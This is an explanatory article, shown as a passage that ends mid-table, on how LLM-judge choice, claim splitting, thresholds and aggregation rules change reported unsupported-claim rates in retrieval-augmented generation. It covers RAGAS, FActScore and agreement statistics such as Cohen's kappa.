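# Judging whether claims are supported by evidence: how far the scores depend on the language-model judge

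## What does it mean for a claim to be supported, and what is a judge model?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions from documents instead of from memory. A search step finds relevant passages, and the model writes an answer from them, usually with citations. AI search engines and literature-review assistants work this way. RAG is appealing because each statement should lead to a passage that the reader can open to check it.

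RAG reduces invented statements but does not eliminate them. A model may add a detail from its training data, merge two passages into a claim that neither contains, or attach a citation to the wrong sentence. Measuring how often this happens requires comparing each statement with its passage. Developers now usually use a second language model, called a judge, to do this, and the share of statements reported as unsupported depends heavily on which judge they choose.

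A *claim* here is one factual statement taken from a generated answer, small enough to check by itself. The *evidence* is the set of passages or documents used to check it. A claim is *supported*, or grounded, if it is stated in the evidence or follows from it, whether or not the claim is true.

### Support is not truth

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) uses as an example an encyclopedia passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release of his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, as November 1968. Suppose a system has only this passage and writes that Harrison was born in Liverpool. The claim is true but unsupported, because the passage contains nothing about Liverpool. If the passage had a misprint, 1986 for 1968, and the system repeated it, that claim would be fully supported even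 though it was false.

The Liverpool claim is absent from the original passage, whereas a claim that the album came out in 1970 would contradict it. Many reported rates combine these two failures, and absence is more common. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark the faulty words in thousands of RAG answers and found baseless information more often than conflicting information, especially in question answering. A check that looked only for contradictions would miss most of these failures.

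Niu and colleagues deliberately count a statement as a fault if the source doesn't support it, even if it is true. For example, if a system writes that a restaurant takes credit cards and the source doesn't mention payment, the annotators mark it. Niu and colleagues chose this rule because models often get such details wrong when they supply them from memory, partly because the memory is out of date. They also tag these cases separately, so that anyone who disagrees can exclude them.

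A citation can point to a real source that does not support the claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, give the example of an answer that says the James Webb Space Telescope captured the first direct image of an exoplanet and links to a real NASA page. The page reports that researchers used the telescope to confirm an exoplanet, which is a different achievement. Software can detect an invented reference by looking it up, but someone has to read the page to find this kind of error. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, therefore treat whether a source exists and whether it supports a claim as separate questions, of which only the second needs a judge.

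### The "according to" test

The modern notion of support comes from Rashkin and colleagues, who proposed a single definition, *attributable to identified sources* (AIS), for summarization, dialogue and table description. Researchers in these areas had each been writing their own instructions for annotators, which made their results hard to compare or repeat. Under AIS, a system produces a sentence *s* and points to some parts *P* of a body of documents. The sentence is attributable to *P* if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s", reading *s* as of a given time.

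The sentence first has to make sense on its own. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and when he was that age, so the test applies to a paraphrase that keeps the meaning outside the conversation, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released." A sentence that nobody can interpret fails without being checked against the source.

That paraphrase also shows that support can require inference. The number 25 appears nowhere in the passage; the reader gets it by subtracting one date from another. The definition leaves open how much inference is allowed, and Rashkin and colleagues give a harder case. The evidence lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the full *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these three films make up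 the trilogy and assume that all three figures refer to the cinema versions. Readers will disagree about whether to accept the claim. Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each example and went by the majority.

The phrase "a chosen level of confidence" leaves open how strict the test is, so two careful readers can use different thresholds and both apply the definition correctly.

Researchers also need a rule for scoring partly supported statements. Rashkin and colleagues failed a whole output if any part of it failed. Liu and colleagues used a yes-or-no test for sentences but graded individual citations as giving full, partial or no support. Other researchers have separated statements that the evidence contradicts from those it merely doesn't support. A partly supported statement can therefore count as a failure in one study and a partial success in another, even if the judges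 make no mistakes.

### From paid readers to judges

The early audits used human annotators. Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines and had 34 of them check the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the generated sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

Doing this once is affordable, but repeating it is expensive. *AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at about $15 an hour for about 15 examples, or a dollar each. At that price, a developer who tests twenty versions of a system on a thousand questions, with ten claims per answer, would pay around $200,000.

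Even well-funded evaluations cannot afford to check every citation by hand. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of public evaluations backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), included a RAG track in 2024. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) explain in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* that systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence and that the budget did not cover reading them all. NIST's assessors read only the first passage cited for each sentence, on 36 topics, and still produced nearly 11,000 labels.

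Thakur and colleagues gave the same pairs of sentence and passage to GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI. In each prompt, they gave the model one statement and one passage, advised it to consider whether one could accurately put "according to the citation" in front of the statement, and required it to answer with one of three labels (full, partial or no support) without explanation. From here on, *judge* means a language model prompted to decide whether evidence supports a claim or an answer. The test is almost word for word that of Rashkin and colleagues, with a model replacing the generic hearer. For the 2025 round, described in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) again used a judge alongside the human assessors, this time the open model GPT-OSS 120B.

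Some alternatives to a judge model cost less to run. A *trained checker* is a smaller model with fixed weights, trained to score whether a text supports a claim. A *deterministic check*, such as a count of the words that the claim and evidence share, always returns the same value for the same input. Developers who want to use a judge can install packages such as RAGAS, which include the judge's prompts.

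A *human label*, a person's decision on whether a claim is supported, is still the reference for testing all of these. Thakur and colleagues found mistakes in such labels. Some assessors overlooked a supporting sentence in the middle of a passage, and others marked a sentence as supported when nothing in the passage supported it, probably because they knew the topic. But support is defined by what a hearer would affirm, so only more careful reading can correct a doubtful label.

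Researchers have published collections of such labels, and three of them recur throughout the literature on judges:

- RAGTruth, from Niu and colleagues, holds 17,790 answers that six language models wrote for question answering, business descriptions and news summaries, with the unsupported words marked. By the human labels, 43.1% of the answers contain at least one fault.
- AttributionBench, from Li and colleagues, merges samples from seven earlier datasets and reduces their labels to two, attributable and not attributable, in equal numbers.
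- SciFact, from Wadden, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fact or Fiction*, pairs 1,409 expert-written scientific claims with abstracts from a corpus of 5,183. It labels 556 claims as supported, 337 as refuted and 516 as lacking enough information either way.

All three datasets are still in use. In 2026, Goo and colleagues tested judges and trained checkers on SciFact. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) used AttributionBench in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, and *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used RAGTruth. The proportions of labels in AttributionBench and SciFact don't estimate how often real systems go wrong, because they reflect choices made in building the datasets. Li and colleagues balanced AttributionBench so that half its claims are unsupported, and an expert wrote negated versions of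 existing claims so that SciFact would have refuted ones.

### Catch rate, false-flag rate and operating point

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels gives two numbers. The *catch rate* is the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags, and the *false-flag rate* is the share of supported claims that it flags. Together, the two rates on a given dataset are the judge's *operating point*.

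Take 100 claims of which, by human labels, 20 are unsupported and 80 supported, and give them to three imaginary judges.

| Judge | Flagged, of 20 unsupported | Flagged, of 80 supported | Catch rate | False-flag rate | Reported unsupported-claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 18 | 20 | 90% | 25% | 38% |
| Middling | 12 | 8 | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Lenient | 10 | 4 | 50% | 5% | 14% |

The last column follows from the others. If *u* is the true share of unsupported claims, then

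reported rate = *u* × catch rate + (1 − *u*) × false-flag rate.

The strict judge flags 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.38 of all claims as unsupported, nearly double the true rate. It misses only a tenth of the unsupported claims, but more than half of its flags fall on claims that human readers accept. The middling judge reports the true 20%, but only because its eight misses and eight false flags cancel out. Anyone who used its flags to correct the answers would change eight supported claims and overlook eight unsupported ones.

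False flags distort the score most when few of a system's claims are unsupported. If only 5 of the 100 claims were unsupported, the strict judge would still mark about 28% as unsupported, and nearly all of those flags would be wrong.

Published papers seldom use the names "catch rate" and "false-flag rate", and the usual statistical terms are easy to misread because their meaning depends on which class the researchers call "positive". Goo and colleagues treat *supported* as positive. Their table gives a trained checker called AttrScore-3B a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.54 on SciFact. The recall is one minus the false-flag rate, so the checker wrongly flags 10% of supported claims. The specificity is the catch rate, so it catches 54% of unsupported claims. Niu and colleagues treat faulty answers as positive, so the 97.9% recall they report for a prompted GPT-4-turbo is a catch rate,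 counted over whole answers. In Li and colleagues, a "false positive" is an unsupported claim that was judged supported. The "citation recall" of Liu and colleagues is the share of an answer's sentences that the citations fully support, so it measures the answer rather than a judge.

The unit of counting can also mislead. An *unsupported-claim rate* is the share of claims, citations or answers that a named judge marks as unsupported, and the figure depends on which of the three is counted. If one of an answer's ten claims is unsupported, the rate for that answer is 10% when counting claims and 100% when counting answers. For the same set of answers, the audit by Liu and colleagues found that 48.5% of sentences lacked full support and 25.5% of citations failed to support their sentence.

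Even when the unit, the definition of support and the answers stay the same, the reported rate can change because it depends on the judge's threshold for counting a claim as supported. Goo and colleagues scored one set of answers from scientific research assistants with five different judges and trained checkers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%.

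## How does a judge model turn an answer into a support score?

A figure like 3% or 18% depends on more than the choice of judge model. Goo and colleagues argue that unsupported-claim rates from two papers are comparable only if both papers name the same verifier and protocol. The protocol covers how the answer becomes a list of claims, which text the judge reads, which verdicts it can return and how those verdicts become a number. Developers can change the score at each of these steps without changing the judge model.

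### RAGAS and FActScore

The faithfulness score in the RAGAS package needs only two prompts. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, give a language model the question and the answer and tell it to write one or more statements for each sentence of the answer. They then give it the retrieved passages and the whole list of statements, and the model writes a short explanation and a yes or no for each. The score is

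*F* = |*V*| / |*S*|,

where |*S*| is the number of statements and |*V*| the number that got a yes. For a single answer, 1 − *F* is the unsupported-claim rate, counted over claims.

The *Faithfulness* page in the current documentation for the Ragas package gives an example. The question is where and when Einstein was born, and the evidence describes him as German-born and gives the date as 14 March 1879. A system answers that he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The judge model splits this answer into one statement about the place and one about the date. It accepts the place and rejects the date, so the answer scores 0.5.

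Es and colleagues tested the procedure on 50 Wikipedia pages. For each page, they had ChatGPT answer a question once with the page and once without it, and asked people which answer was more faithful. RAGAS gave the higher score to the answer people chose in 95% of cases. When the researchers instead asked ChatGPT to rate each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10, agreement fell to 72%, although some of that drop may come from ties, which they broke at random. The test is fairly easy, since an answer written without the source usually differs a lot from one written with it. It also checks only which answer scores higher, so a judge that scored every answer 0.2 too low would have done just as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reported 96% agreement with human annotators for a RAGAS-style procedure in Romanian, using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge.

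Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) scored text claim by claim in *FActScore*, a few months before RAGAS. They had language models write biographies and checked them against Wikipedia. The unit they scored was the *atomic fact*, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information, because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported facts. A yes-or-no verdict on such a sentence ignores the supported part, and people can disagree about what a "partial" label means. An answer's score is the share of its atomic facts that Wikipedia supports, and a model's score is the average over its answers.

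At first, people checked the facts, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues then automated the process. One model splits the text into facts, a search step finds Wikipedia passages for each one, and another model labels the fact true or false based on those passages.

### Who splits the answer

Even if the judge makes no mistakes, the way an answer is split into claims can decide its score. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." If the evidence describes Babbage as an English mathematician and philosopher, the sentence's score can depend on how it is split.

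| How the sentence is split | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician; philosopher; food critic; French | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Mathematician (the rest left out) | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Wanner and colleagues used several methods to split the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 models, into claims, and the FActScore changed with the method. The average number of claims per biography that followed from the original sentence ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, with FActScore's own prompt at about 32. The instructions in these prompts are nearly interchangeable, so the worked examples probably matter more. For the method that averaged 42.3, Wanner and colleagues took the example sentences from FActScore's prompt and split them by hand into smaller pieces.

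The score also depends on which model splits the answer into claims. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o extracted an average of 22.4 claims per article and Gemma-27b extracted 14.0. If each list contained the same three unsupported claims, the share of unsupported claims would be 13% with GPT-4o and 21% with Gemma-27b.

By default, RAGAS uses the same model to split an answer into claims and to judge whether the evidence supports each claim, so replacing the judge also replaces the model that splits the answers. Anyone who wants to compare only the verdicts has to split the answers once and give every judge the same list of claims.

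Models seem to make few outright errors when they split an answer into claims. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 made no sense out of context, and the model had left out three claims. Splitters differ mostly in how finely they divide an answer.

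Claims that make no sense alone do affect the verdicts, though. *DnDScore* (2024) compared verdicts on bare claims with verdicts on the same claims after a model had added context. In nearly half of the claims that switched from unsupported to supported, the model had replaced a pronoun. Only about 3% of claims switched the other way. A splitter that leaves pronouns in place therefore raises the unsupported-claim rate, even if the full answer was clear.

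Very short answers can be hard to score. In *The LLM Pro Finance Suite*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2025) asked two models for a company's net operating cash flow in 2023. The excerpt they supplied as evidence gave two figures, $5,641 and $9,108, without saying which year each belonged to. One model answered "$5,641" and got a faithfulness score of 0.20. The other wrote a full sentence with $9,108 and got 1.00. Both figures appear in the evidence, so Caillaut and colleagues consider this a failure of the judge, which they attribute to their model's terse style. The 0.20 is also odd because an answer with one claim can only score 0 or 1 as a ratio of supported claims to total claims. Either the judge found five or more claims in a single figure, or the score came from the 1-to-5 grade that they also request in their prompt.

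### Whether a refusal or a piece of advice is a claim

Answers also contain sentences that don't state facts about the topic, such as "I do not have that information" or "you should check with the embassy". A protocol needs a rule for handling these sentences, and the rules differ between protocols.

FActScore leaves out answers in which the model declines to respond. It keeps facts that annotators marked as irrelevant to the question, and counts them as not supported. Min and colleagues publish the share of each label, so it is possible to work out roughly what other rules would have given for the same human labels:

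| Rule | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Irrelevant facts left out as well | 49.5% | 64.5% | 85.4% |
| Declined answers counted as zero | 42.3% | 50.0% | 64.9% |

PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, gains most from leaving out irrelevant facts because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Its lead over ChatGPT grows from 13 to 21 points. ChatGPT loses most from the last rule because it declined about 14% of the requests. The three systems rank in the same order under all three rules.

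For RAG answers, the splitting prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) tells the model to leave out hedges and statements that the evidence is insufficient, unless they assert a fact themselves. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, puts similar rules in the judge's prompt. Under those rules, advice is not a claim unless it states a fact, and "I don't know" is acceptable, but "I don't know, but it usually depends on your income" contains a claim. RAGAS has no such exemption, and in Mohammadi's pilot it gave lower scores to answers that correctly withheld information. Without an exemption, a system that admits gaps can score below one that doesn't mention them. For example, an answer with three supported claims and the sentence "the documents do not cover this" scores 0.75 if that sentence counts as an unsupported claim and 1.0 if it isn't counted.

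### What the judge reads

Judges do much worse without the evidence. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check atomic facts both from memory and with retrieved Wikipedia passages. It gave InstructGPT's biographies a score of 82.1% from memory and 47.6% with the passages, while the score from human labels was 42.5%. When working from memory, ChatGPT also ranked the three systems in the wrong order, with PerplexityAI last instead of first.

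Cutting the evidence short is a milder version of the same problem, and it is easy to do by accident when passages are long and tokens cost money. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, shortened reference texts to roughly their first sentence and left the labels unchanged. On 50 examples from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions whose reference answers cover several readings, accuracy fell by 20 to 24 points with both judges tested. Accuracy didn't change on TruthfulQA, which collects questions that invite common misconceptions. The judges may have been right about the shortened text, because an answer that matches the full reference goes beyond its first sentence, and a judge that sees only that sentence should mark the rest as unsupported.

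A judge checking citations to scientific papers can be given either the abstract or the full text. The judge in *MagTrace* (2026) reads only abstracts. For a model answering without search, it found that the abstract contradicted the claim in 21 of 122 citations (17%). Those 122 exclude the many cited papers with no abstract available. *InsightRAG* (2026) gives the judge the full paper, but when a reference cannot be verified, it skips the judge and marks the reference as unsupported. Citations that cannot be checked therefore count as failures in *InsightRAG* but are left out of the 17% in *MagTrace*.

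Some protocols also show the judge one document at a time. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) does this in its version of RAGAS because the documents don't all fit in the model's input. A claim that combines facts from several documents will then fail. For example, if three documents each gave the running time of one *Lord of the Rings* film, none of them alone would support a total of 558 minutes. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) avoids this problem by checking each claim against small chunks first and then against the full text, using the earlier result only as a hint.

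### From verdict to number

RAGAS allows only a yes or no verdict on each claim. FActScore's automatic version picks whichever of the words "True" and "False" the model gives the higher probability, which amounts to a cut-off of 0.5. The *Faithfulness* documentation for DeepEval, a competing package, describes a mode in which a separate model gives each claim a probability. Claims above 0.65 count as truthful, those below 0.35 as contradictory, and the rest as borderline. Lowering the upper cut-off to 0.5 could raise the share of claims counted as truthful even if the model's probabilities stayed the same.

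Judges can also give grades. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges rate RAG answers from 1 to 3 and summaries from 1 to 5. Grades work well for comparisons, but turning them into an unsupported-claim rate requires deciding whether a 2 out of 3 counts as supported.

The same decision comes up whenever a judge may answer "ambiguous" or "partially supported". Caillaut and colleagues use four labels: supported, contradicted, unsupported and ambiguous, where ambiguous includes partly supported claims. The faithfulness they report is

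(supported + ambiguous) / all claims.

Their prompt also has the judge compute a "support rate" that leaves the ambiguous claims out of the numerator, so a single run yields two figures. *InsightRAG* likewise merges partial with full support, whereas *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) accepts only claims labelled supported.

DeepEval is the most lenient. It defines a claim as truthful if it doesn't contradict the retrieved text, and by default it doesn't penalise ambiguous claims. Under that definition, the unsupported claim about George Harrison's birthplace would pass. According to the same page, however, a true claim absent from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful, which seems inconsistent with the definition.

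Take ten claims, of which the judge finds six supported, two ambiguous, one absent from the evidence and one contradicted by it:

| Which claims pass | Unsupported-claim rate |
|---|---|
| Supported only | 40% |
| Supported or ambiguous | 20% |
| Everything not contradicted | 10% |

The judge has returned the same ten verdicts in every row.

### Counting claims or counting answers

Once the judge has given each claim a verdict, the researcher has to combine the verdicts into a score for the answer. RAGAS and FActScore report the share of claims that pass. *EvoTrustRAG* and *Retromorphic Testing* count an answer as unsupported if at least one of its claims fails, and DeepEval offers this rule as a "strict mode". The rule makes sense where one invented detail does harm, as in medical or legal advice, but it also means that a single claim the judge wrongly fails makes the whole answer count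 as unsupported.

Suppose a judge wrongly flags 5% of supported claims. If every claim in a set of answers is supported, the judge reports a claim-level rate of 5%. At answer level, an answer with nine supported claims passes only if the judge accepts all nine. If its errors are independent, that happens with probability 0.95⁹, about 63%, so the judge flags the answer with probability

1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%.

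*Averaging Bias* (2026) used FActScore's splitting prompt on two sets of summaries and got 4.7 and 5.0 claims per sentence, so an answer with nine claims is only about two sentences long. The biographies that Min and colleagues collected averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the model.

| Supported claims in the answer | Answer flagged, 5% false-flag rate | Answer flagged, 1% false-flag rate |
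|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 9 | 37% | 9% |
| 26 | 74% | 23% |
| 41 | 88% | 34% |

To wrongly flag no more than 5% of nine-claim answers, the judge would need a false-flag rate below 0.6% per claim. Real errors tend to cluster, for example when one confusing passage makes the judge wrongly flag several claims. When they do, fewer answers are affected than the table shows. But the share of wrongly flagged answers can't fall below the false-flag rate for a single claim.

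The answer-level rule also gives worse scores to answers with more claims. If two systems never wrote an unsupported claim, this judge would still flag 5% of each system's claims. At answer level, it would flag 37% of answers from a system that writes nine claims per answer and 88% from one that writes 41. A finer splitter also raises the answer-level rate, because it divides each answer into more claims.

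Catch rates also rise, partly because the judge flags supported claims by mistake. If the same judge catches 60% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, it flags an answer with one unsupported claim among nine with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.95⁸, about 73%. Of every 100 such answers, it flags about 73, and in about 13 of those it misses the unsupported claim and flags only supported ones. Anyone who tests a judge only on whether it flags the right answers will therefore overrate it.

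Claim-level results can be combined across answers in different ways. FActScore averages the answers' scores, so an answer with one claim counts as much as an answer with forty. If one answer's only claim is unsupported and all nine claims in another are supported, the average is 50%, while pooling the ten claims gives 90%.

### When splitting helps

These steps might be unnecessary if a judge could read the whole answer and decide how well it is supported. Zhang compared the two approaches using the same judge model, inputs and level of detail in the instructions. The experiment used 200 questions from each of three datasets, with two answers per question, giving 400 rows per dataset. One answer copies the reference word for word and is labelled "supported". In TruthfulQA, the other answer is a misconception, labelled "unsupported". In ASQA and in QAMPARI, whose questions have lists as answers,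 the other answer gives only half of what the reference contains and is labelled "partially supported".

Three judges, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini Flash Lite, labelled every row under each of four prompts. Under the first prompt, the judge split the answer into claims and checked each one against the reference, much as RAGAS does but in a single call. Under the second, the holistic prompt, it followed a rubric with instructions not to split anything. Under the third, it split the reference and checked whether the answer covered each part, and under the fourth it split both. Each cell below gives accuracy, with average tokens per call in brackets.

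| Dataset and prompt | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, split answer | 97.5% (336) | 97.8% (285) | 96.3% (295) |
| TruthfulQA, holistic | 97.0% (365) | 96.8% (292) | 93.0% (309) |
| TruthfulQA, split reference | 98.5% (327) | 97.3% (286) | 95.5% (296) |
| TruthfulQA, split both | 98.0% (431) | 98.0% (378) | 96.8% (397) |
| ASQA, split answer | 77.8% (570) | 56.5% (475) | 55.0% (505) |
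| ASQA, holistic | 85.0% (493) | 72.0% (410) | 69.8% (424) |
| ASQA, split reference | 97.5% (631) | 93.3% (526) | 86.8% (547) |
| ASQA, split both | 90.0% (852) | 80.3% (701) | 75.5% (738) |
| QAMPARI, split answer | 97.5% (803) | 92.8% (676) | 95.3% (599) |
| QAMPARI, holistic | 99.3% (511) | 99.8% (420) | 99.3% (423) |
| QAMPARI, split reference | 99.5% (862) | 99.5% (701) | 99.8% (689) |
| QAMPARI, split both | 98.3% (1,258) | 98.8% (981) | 99.3% (896) |

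On ASQA and QAMPARI, splitting the answer, as RAGAS does, is less accurate than the holistic prompt and uses more tokens. The accuracy is lower because the labels depend on completeness, and a list of the answer's own claims can't show what the answer left out. For example, one ASQA reference says that construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started on 28 July 1923 and that work on the arch began in 1928. The half answer gives only the 1923 date, so its label is "partially supported". The answer-splitting judge called it supported, which is correct by the "according to" test because the reference states that date, but counts as an error against the label. Splitting the reference instead gives the judge a list of claims to look for in the answer, so it can detect omissions. This is why it does so well on ASQA, where it uses 28 to 29% more tokens than the holistic prompt.

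Zhang relabelled 60 rows by hand and accepted nine of the ASQA half answers as supported. Against these labels, the ranking of the three methods reversed for every judge. Splitting the answer got 54, 54 and 55 rows right under the three judges, compared with 52, 53 and 53 for the holistic prompt and 50, 51 and 52 for splitting the reference. Adjacent methods differ by only one or two rows, and one person labelled them all, so this is weak evidence of how large the differences are. The reversal is still consistent with the explanation that the ASQA result reflects omissions.

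TruthfulQA is the better guide to support in the narrow sense, and splitting the answer helps a little there. It beat the holistic prompt by 3.3 points with Gemini Flash Lite and by 3.0 with a fourth judge, Sonnet 4.6, and used slightly fewer tokens. With Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1, the gain was a point or less and could be due to chance. In one row, the question is which side of the road people have to drive on. The reference answer is that it depends on the country, and the answer being judged is the right-hand side. Opus 4.6 called this unsupported when it split the answer and partially supported when it didn't. But the supported answers in this experiment are all exact copies of the reference, and the judges accepted at least 94% of them under every prompt. Real answers paraphrase, and judges are more likely to wrongly flag paraphrases, so the experiment can't show whether splitting leads to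 more false flags.

Splitting sentences into claims has a clearer advantage when the system must still search for evidence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) argues that searching with a whole sentence is less likely to find the passage that disproves one detail in it. The paper's trained splitter also improved F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by about two points over an earlier method that produced almost the same number of claims, so where a sentence is split matters as well as how many claims result.

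*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that splitting claims doesn't consistently improve verification across judges of different strength and inputs of different length. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) found that a scheme that sorts every claim into six fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why and how) breaks short claims into fragments too vague to check. Splitting a claim into only as many facts as it contains avoided the worst of these problems.

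## How much does the score change when only the judge changes?

Goo and colleagues report a range of 3% to 18% for citations. The choice of checker accounts for only part of that range, but their data allow a comparison in which little besides the checker changes.

### One set of answers, five checkers

Goo and colleagues had four open models write cited answers to questions that draw on several scientific papers. Two models came from Google's Gemma 4 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.6 family, all with roughly 30 billion parameters. Each model answered using prompts from OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two published systems for summarising scientific literature, and also answered without retrieval as a baseline. The researchers fixed the retrieved passages in advance, so the systems differed in how they wrote and cited rather than in what they retrieved.

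Five checkers then scored the citations. Two were trained checkers: AttrScore-3B and a DeBERTa model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The other three were GPT-4o, the RAGAS procedure and OpenScholar's own citation check.

AttrScore marked about 3% of the baseline's citations as unsupported, while DeBERTa's rates were roughly 14% to 18%. The 3% and the 18% probably come from different answers, because the two literature systems had unsupported rates a few points higher than the baseline under every checker. On the same answers, the highest rate was three to six times the lowest.

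Two other results in the paper make it possible to separate the effects.

| What changes | What stays the same | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Checker: AttrScore, GPT-4o, DeBERTa | 300 cited sentences | 4.3%, 6.7%, 17.7% |
| System: baseline, OpenScholar, PaperQA2 | AttrScore with one threshold | 2.5%, 3.3%, 6.1% |

The second row pools the four models and uses a threshold that Goo and colleagues chose for a guarantee on the catch rate. Changing the checker moved the rate by 13 points, while changing the system moved it by less than 4. Rates for individual combinations of model and system varied more, from 0.8% for Gemma-4-26B in the baseline to 9.5% for Qwen3.6-35B with PaperQA2. Each of those two rates is based on 250 citations, and the 95% confidence interval for the higher one is 6.5% to 13.8%.

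In the first row, too, more than the judge changes. AttrScore and DeBERTa process each passage in overlapping windows of 600 characters and accept a claim if any window supports it, whereas GPT-4o processes the whole passage at once.

Goo and colleagues also ran the checkers on 208 SciFact pairs with human labels. Converted from their recall and specificity, the operating points are:

| Checker | Catch rate | False-flag rate |
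|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's check | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% |

They conclude that most of the increase from the lenient to the strict checkers consists of false flags. That is plausible, but the checkers can't have had these flag rates on the research answers. A checker that flags 75% of supported claims and 97% of unsupported ones must flag at least 75% of any set of citations, but DeBERTa flagged only 17.7%. Likewise, GPT-4o should have flagged at least 54%, but it flagged only 6.7%. Both must have had far lower false-flag rates on the research answers, perhaps because a model that writes from a passage stays close to the passage's wording. Nobody labelled those 300 sentences by hand, so the share of DeBERTa's flags that were false is unknown.

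### Agreement on what to flag

Two judges can report the same rate and still flag different citations. For example, judges A and B could each flag 10 of the same 100 citations, with only three flagged by both.

| | B flags | B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| A accepts | 7 | 83 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Both judges mark 10 of the 100 citations as unsupported, an unsupported-claim rate of 10%, but they agree on only 3 of those citations. Their raw agreement is 86%, mostly because there are 83 citations that neither judge marks as unsupported.

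*Class-specific agreement* looks at one verdict at a time. It is twice the number of citations to which both judges gave that verdict, divided by the sum of the numbers to which each gave it:

- on "supported", 2 × 83 / (90 + 90) = 0.92
- on "flagged", 2 × 3 / (10 + 10) = 0.30

*Cohen's kappa* is the most common statistic in this literature. It corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

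κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected if each judge kept its flag rate but flagged at random. Here *p*ₑ = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.04 / 0.18 = 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share that the two judges flag. With *q* = 0.1, chance agreement is 0.18, and AC1 is 0.68 / 0.82 = 0.83.

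The same 100 pairs of verdicts therefore give a kappa of 0.22 and an AC1 of 0.83. Kappa is low because flags are rare. When both judges accept 90% of citations, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, and their actual agreement of 86% is only slightly higher. If each judge flagged 50 citations, with 43 flagged by both, raw agreement would still be 86%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72.

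Some researchers treat this as a flaw in kappa and call it the kappa paradox. But when two judges flag the same share *q*, kappa simplifies to

κ = (*F* − *q*) / (1 − *q*),

where *F* is their agreement on "flagged". In the example, kappa is low because the judges share only three of their ten flags, which matters to anyone who plans to act on those flags. AC1 can look reassuring even when the flags have nothing in common. If A and B each flagged ten citations and none were the same, raw agreement would be 80% and AC1 would be 0.76. Kappa would be −0.11.

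The figures from Goo and colleagues for their 300 sentences look much like the worked example. In the table below, the flag counts are calculated from their published rates. The last column gives the agreement on "flagged" that the two checkers would reach if the stricter one also flagged every sentence that the more lenient one flagged.

| Pair | Flags | Shared flags | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on "supported" | Agreement on "flagged" | Highest possible |
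|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore, DeBERTa | 13, 53 | 9 | 84% | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
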